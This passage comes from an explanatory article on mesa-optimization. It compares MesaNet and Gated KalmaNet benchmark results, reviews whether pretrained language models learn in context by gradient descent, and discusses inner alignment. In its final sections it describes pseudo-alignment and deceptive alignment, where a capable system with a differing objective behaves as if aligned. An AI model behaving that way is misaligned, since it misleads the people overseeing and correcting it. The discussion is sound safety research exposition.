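| DeltaNet | 40.5 | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 39.5 | 44.8 | 50.8 |
| Transformer, 1,024-token window | 40.8 | 45.7 | 51.4 |
| Transformer | 52.3 | 45.5 | 51.6 |

MesaNet narrowly beats the other recurrent models on recall and global reasoning. Its lead over the best existing one was larger at 400 million parameters, at 2.8 points rather than 1.3 on recall and 0.7 rather than 0.2 on global reasoning. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that exact solving helps more in larger models.

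The near-tie with the Transformer on global reasoning is also less impressive than it looks, because a Transformer that attends only to the last 1,024 tokens does just as well. The local benchmarks distinguish even less between models, since a Transformer with a four-token window scores 49.6 on them.

MesaNet trails the full Transformer by more than ten points on recall, and solving the layer's fitting problem more accurately cannot close this kind of gap. Keys in these models have 128 numbers, so one head's matrix can reproduce arbitrary values exactly for at most 128 linearly independent keys. Beyond that, even the best linear fit must trade accuracy on some keys for accuracy on others, whereas a Transformer can look up every token in its window.

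Perplexity shows a similar pattern when broken down by position. Averaged over six text collections, MesaNet scored 13.79, better than Gated DeltaNet's 13.87 and about the same as the Transformer. But it predicted better than the Transformer over roughly the first 500 tokens and worse after that. This is a drawback for a recurrent model, because its savings in memory and computation matter most in long texts.

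MesaNet learned better than the Transformer from examples in the prompt. On word-unscrambling tasks with 100 examples, it scored 10.1 to the Transformer's 7.0, but it did worse at translation.

The researchers trained with 30 solver steps at every position. At inference, they used a rule that stops the solver once the remaining error is small enough, which cut the average to about 9 steps with no loss of quality. Reducing the steps uniformly instead made predictions worse, especially late in the sequence. In nearly every layer, one or two heads have equations that get harder to solve as the context grows, often because those heads forget almost nothing. Even with the stopping rule, the researchers regard the extra computation as MesaNet's biggest shortcoming.

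### Later work on stability and speed

Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025) have since adopted the same regression objective in *Gated KalmaNet*, but they solve it differently. They object that rounding errors can make MesaNet's solution inaccurate. Language models usually train in a low-precision number format with a relative rounding error of about 0.007. In the worst case, solving a linear system multiplies that error by the condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest to its smallest eigenvalue. For MesaNet this ratio reaches about 500, so the worst-case error is about 3.5 times as large as the solution itself.

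A worst case may not occur in practice, and the MesaNet models did train successfully. But Peng and colleagues report that their training runs with MesaNet's public code repeatedly failed because it produced invalid numbers. They also compared gradients from conjugate-gradient layers with exact gradients. The relative difference was about 0.001 for a single layer but close to 1 in a five-layer network, too large for the gradients to be useful for training.

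Their own layer uses Chebyshev iteration, the accelerated correction scheme that von Oswald and colleagues had suggested for Transformers. The layer's gradients stayed within about a millionth of the exact ones. It also strengthens the penalty as the accumulated keys grow, which keeps the condition number below a fixed bound.

At 2.8 billion parameters, Gated KalmaNet averaged 58.9 on ten benchmarks, against 57.0 for Gated DeltaNet and 63.9 for a Transformer. The Transformer's lead comes entirely from two tests of extracting information from documents. On one of them, Gated KalmaNet scored 12.9 and the Transformer 58.5. On the other eight benchmarks, Gated KalmaNet was about two points ahead of the Transformer. MesaNet has the same weakness, though it is smaller and uses a different solver, which suggests that the fixed-size memory is the cause.

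Peng and colleagues nearly closed the gap by combining such layers with ordinary attention, and they have released hybrids with 8 and 32 billion parameters. *Priming* (2026) describes how to build hybrids from trained Transformers, with Gated KalmaNet as one of the available layers.

Tumma and colleagues give up exactness for speed. Their layer keeps only the diagonal of the matrix whose inverse is $R_t$, so inverting it only requires dividing each coordinate by a number. At 340 million parameters, the layer trained more than 20% faster than MesaNet. At 1 billion, adding this approximation to Gated DeltaNet raised its average score from 55.4 to 56.4 on common-sense reasoning and from 33.9 to 35.0 on retrieval. Their main language benchmarks compare the layer with the DeltaNet family but not with MesaNet, so they don't show how much the approximation reduces quality.

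The mesa-layer is also useful in the theory of neural network training. Gradient descent changes a linear layer's weights by adding up products of error signals and inputs, a sum with the same form as linear attention over past training examples. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) shows that replacing that linear attention with a mesa-layer yields FOOF, an existing optimizer. FOOF trains networks faster than plain gradient descent because it includes the inverse matrix that linear attention leaves out.

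## Whether the result extends to language models and to the mesa-optimization that safety researchers fear

In the 2023 abstract, von Oswald and colleagues suggested that mesa-optimization "might underlie the in-context learning capabilities of large language models". They also attributed the strong performance of Transformers to an architectural bias towards mesa-optimization. The 2024 abstract drops both statements and limits the explanation to the settings they studied.

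The paper linked its Transformers to language models by pointing to similarities in their behavior. Both learn from a few examples, improve when researchers tune the prompt, and can show early ascent. Many learning methods would share these features, so extending the result to language models required tests on those models themselves.

### Tests on pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguished two claims that earlier work had conflated: that some set of weights makes a Transformer learn in context by gradient descent, and that ordinary pretraining on text produces such weights. The hand-built constructions prove the first claim but provide no evidence about the second.

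Researchers tested the second claim on LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using four text classification datasets. They gave the model one to eight worked examples, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, which changes the parameters by gradient descent. Some runs fine-tuned the whole network, and others fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, where the 2022 regression paper suggested the inner model might be. The researchers then compared accuracy and the ten next tokens to which each version assigned the highest probability.

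Prompting and fine-tuning differed on every measure. Their top-ten lists overlapped less than the lists for two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies between 36% and 49%, and it took 512 examples to raise them to between 65% and 75%, roughly what prompting achieved with a handful of examples.

This is good evidence that a prompt does not act like fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against a mesa-optimizer, which would fit a small temporary model to the network's activations without changing the value matrices. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network for such a model.

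Their other main argument is that the order of examples affects LLaMa but not batch gradient descent, which adds up one contribution per example. LLaMa's predictions changed noticeably across ten orderings of the same eight examples, and they changed more than the predictions of gradient descent variants that take examples one at a time. This rules out exact equivalence with batch gradient descent on the examples. However, an autoregressive mesa-optimizer should also be sensitive to order, because a new order creates different spurious pairs. Nobody has shown that this effect is large enough to explain LLaMa's behaviour.

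Shen and colleagues also calculated that, at LLaMa's width, the 2022 construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but the real matrices are far denser. I find this less persuasive than the behavioural tests, because rotating the coordinates in which a network stores its tokens makes the zero entries nonzero without changing what the network computes.

 

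*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) weakened the positive evidence too. Earlier work reported that prompting and fine-tuning change a language model's internal activity in similar ways, but untrained models, which cannot learn in context, reached comparable similarity scores. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), which von Oswald co-wrote, describes the exact mechanism in language models as "still a major open problem".

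### Gradient descent or something faster

Even for linear regression, researchers disagree about which algorithm Transformers learn. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that it resembles Newton's method more than gradient descent. In this setting Newton's method improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S$, the matrix that sums the outer products of the inputs:

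$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad I - M_{k+1}S = (I - M_kS)^2 .$$

Each Newton iteration squares the remaining error, whereas a gradient step multiplies it by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.9, five gradient steps leave 59% of the error. Five Newton iterations reduce an error of 0.9 to about 0.03.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer Transformer on noiseless problems with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. They fitted a new output layer to each intermediate layer to see what the network would have predicted if it had stopped there. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer advanced the prediction about as much as three iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the same layers grew exponentially with depth.

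The gap was clearest when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. With a condition number of 100, gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge, while the Transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on evenly spread inputs. After the same training, an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, did not improve its predictions from layer to layer, so the pattern does not come from the task alone.

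Fu and colleagues do not claim that the network runs Newton's method specifically, since another second-order method fits about as well. They also prove that a Transformer can carry out one Newton iteration per layer, but the proof lets every position attend to later ones. A next-token predictor can't do that, so the construction would run into the same problem there as stacked gradient steps. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* suggests how to reconcile the two accounts, and Fu and colleagues accept that a variant of gradient descent can reach Newton-like speed by approximating the inverse implicitly. In both accounts the network minimizes squared error in context, but with different update rules.

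Zheng and colleagues showed how much the one-layer result depends on the data. In their sequences $W$ multiplies each coordinate by a complex number of length one, so a coordinate that starts at $x$ keeps the size $|x|$ throughout. After a long context, a gradient step predicts $c\,x^2$ times the correct value, where $c$ is the learned step size. The ideal $c$ would be $1/x^2$, which differs between coordinates and sequences. Training has to choose one value, and for long sequences it settles on

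$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

when the starting values are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The average prediction is then only a fifth of the correct value, however long the context. The layer does succeed if every sequence starts from a vector with one nonzero entry of a fixed size. When every sequence starts from a vector of ones, Zheng and colleagues prove that training does not in general lead to plain gradient descent at all, and their simulations point to a preconditioned version.

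### Competing mechanisms

As of 2026, researchers have not agreed on an explanation of in-context learning in language models. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists meta-learning, implicit Bayesian inference and induction heads among the leading hypotheses. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) offers an optimization account for classification, in which Transformers may use kernel gradient descent, meaning gradient descent on implicitly transformed inputs.

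Some of these hypotheses overlap. Regularized least squares gives the most probable $\Phi$ under Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, so a network that computes it is also doing a form of Bayesian inference. Least squares can also make the same predictions as an induction head. Suppose each token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $\sum s_{t'}s_{t'}^\top$ is then diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the number of times each token has occurred. Least squares without a penalty predicts each possible successor in proportion to how often it has followed the current token, as does an induction head that averages over exact matches. The predictions differ only when the vectors for different tokens are not orthogonal, as in von Oswald and colleagues' continuous sequences.

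Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied the discrete case by training two-layer Transformers on sequences from $K$ fixed ten-state Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. To find the circuits involved, they replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. The linear probes in von Oswald and colleagues' work do not intervene on the network in this way.

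With few chains, the network learned to identify which one had produced the sequence and recall its transition probabilities. Early layers compressed the context into a summary of the chain, and later layers used that summary to adjust their output. With many chains, the network counted transitions using an induction head, which also worked on chains it had never seen. At intermediate values of $K$, it first learned to count and later switched to recall. Gibson and colleagues also found a cruder version of each strategy that used only the frequency of single states, bringing the total to four phases.

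These results cover the cases between von Oswald and colleagues' main experiments, which used a new $W$ for every sequence, and their control, which used the same $W$ for all sequences. Text contains both often repeated patterns and new ones, so a language model may well use recall for some tasks and fitting or counting for others.

### What Hubinger and colleagues warned about

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour alone does not make a system an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching.

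Safety researchers expected training to produce mesa-optimizers when optimization helps with the task. If a task is varied enough, storing a good response to every situation takes more capacity than storing a general procedure for working one out. The control with a shared $W$ is consistent with this reasoning, since the network fitted a model in context only when it couldn't memorize the answer.

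The danger Hubinger and colleagues describe comes from the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the training objective, but training only selects a mesa-objective that happens to do well on the training data. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors, where an agent that seeks red things would navigate competently to the wrong place. They call such a system pseudo-aligned, and the task of making the two objectives match inner alignment. Their most serious case is deceptive alignment, in which a capable system with a different objective behaves as if it were aligned.

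The small Transformer clearly meets only one part of the definition, that the process is internal. For one-layer models, the evidence for this comes from the weights themselves. Whether the process is a search is less clear. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because they search a space of parameters, and gradient descent on $\Phi$ does the same on a smaller scale. But the network never explicitly represents a candidate $\Phi$ or compares the scores of several candidates, and in the one-layer case the search is a single step. The requirement of an explicitly represented objective fits worst, because no part of the construction computes the squared error, and the weights only implement the update that follows from it.

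### The debate on the Alignment Forum

Safety researchers argued over this clause on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, in response to the 2022 regression paper. A post summarizing the paper, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, quotes both sides. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

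The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, known for work on reading language models' intermediate predictions, disagreed. A program that can differentiate any function it receives is different from one that computes a single fixed function that happens to be a derivative. The Transformers are the second kind. Nobody could switch them from squared error to absolute error, for example, because a gradient step from zero would then need the sign of each target, which the linear layer cannot compute. Nostalgebraist argued that unless we require that the objective can change, any program counts as optimizing something, since one can always invent a function that its behaviour maximizes.

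The post's author accepted that an optimizer should be retargetable but asked how much, and whether a circuit would qualify if a prompt could switch it between three kinds of error. There may be no sharp boundary. Other commenters pointed out that the 2019 definition does not require an optimizer to seek power, a requirement that would exclude gradient descent itself. Others replied that the danger lies in objectives about consequences in the world, and that fitting a model to data is harmless by comparison. One commenter concluded more narrowly that the result weakens the argument that training is unlikely to produce internal optimizers at all, but leaves open whether training would favour optimizers whose objectives concern consequences.

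A separate forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, reached that conclusion after examining two papers on the subject.

The 2023 paper answers part of nostalgebraist's objection. Its networks assemble their own training set from the context, so the function they minimize changes with every sequence. They also reduced their error on regression problems that were not in their training data. This distinguishes them from a bottle cap, because one fixed procedure finds good solutions to a family of problems. But the context changes only the data, and the weights still fix the squared error and the linear form of the fitted model, so the networks cannot be retargeted in nostalgebraist's sense.

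### Implications for inner alignment

The following analysis goes beyond what the experiments tested. The mesa-objective here has almost the same form as the training objective. Both add up squared errors in predicting the next element, though the mesa-objective covers only one sequence. The finding is therefore an example of learned optimization, but not of training producing an optimizer with a goal very different from the training objective. The close match is unsurprising, since fitting past elements is the natural way to predict future ones in these sequences.

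The match between the internal objective and the training objective can still fail on new data. In the regression tests, the networks formed spurious pairs because they kept applying a pairing rule that had been correct for every training sequence. An ideal next-token predictor would adjust to the new alternation of inputs and targets, and would predict zero wherever an unrelated input came next. The networks instead kept minimizing their internal objective, which no longer served the training objective. This resembles the agent that seeks red things in structure, but the only harm is a worse prediction, and the experiment involves no plans or preferences about the world.

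In a mesa-layer, the designers choose the optimizer and training determines only the objective, as the MesaNet paper notes. Researchers therefore know that the layer optimizes, but they still have to find out what its learned keys and values make it fit. Forum readers disagreed about whether building in the optimizer helps. One thought it better to engineer mesa-optimization than to have it emerge mysteriously, while another doubted that such layers would give much control over what the whole network ends up optimizing. That doubt seems justified, because a layer with a known least-squares solver can still be one component of a larger learned algorithm whose objective nobody chose.
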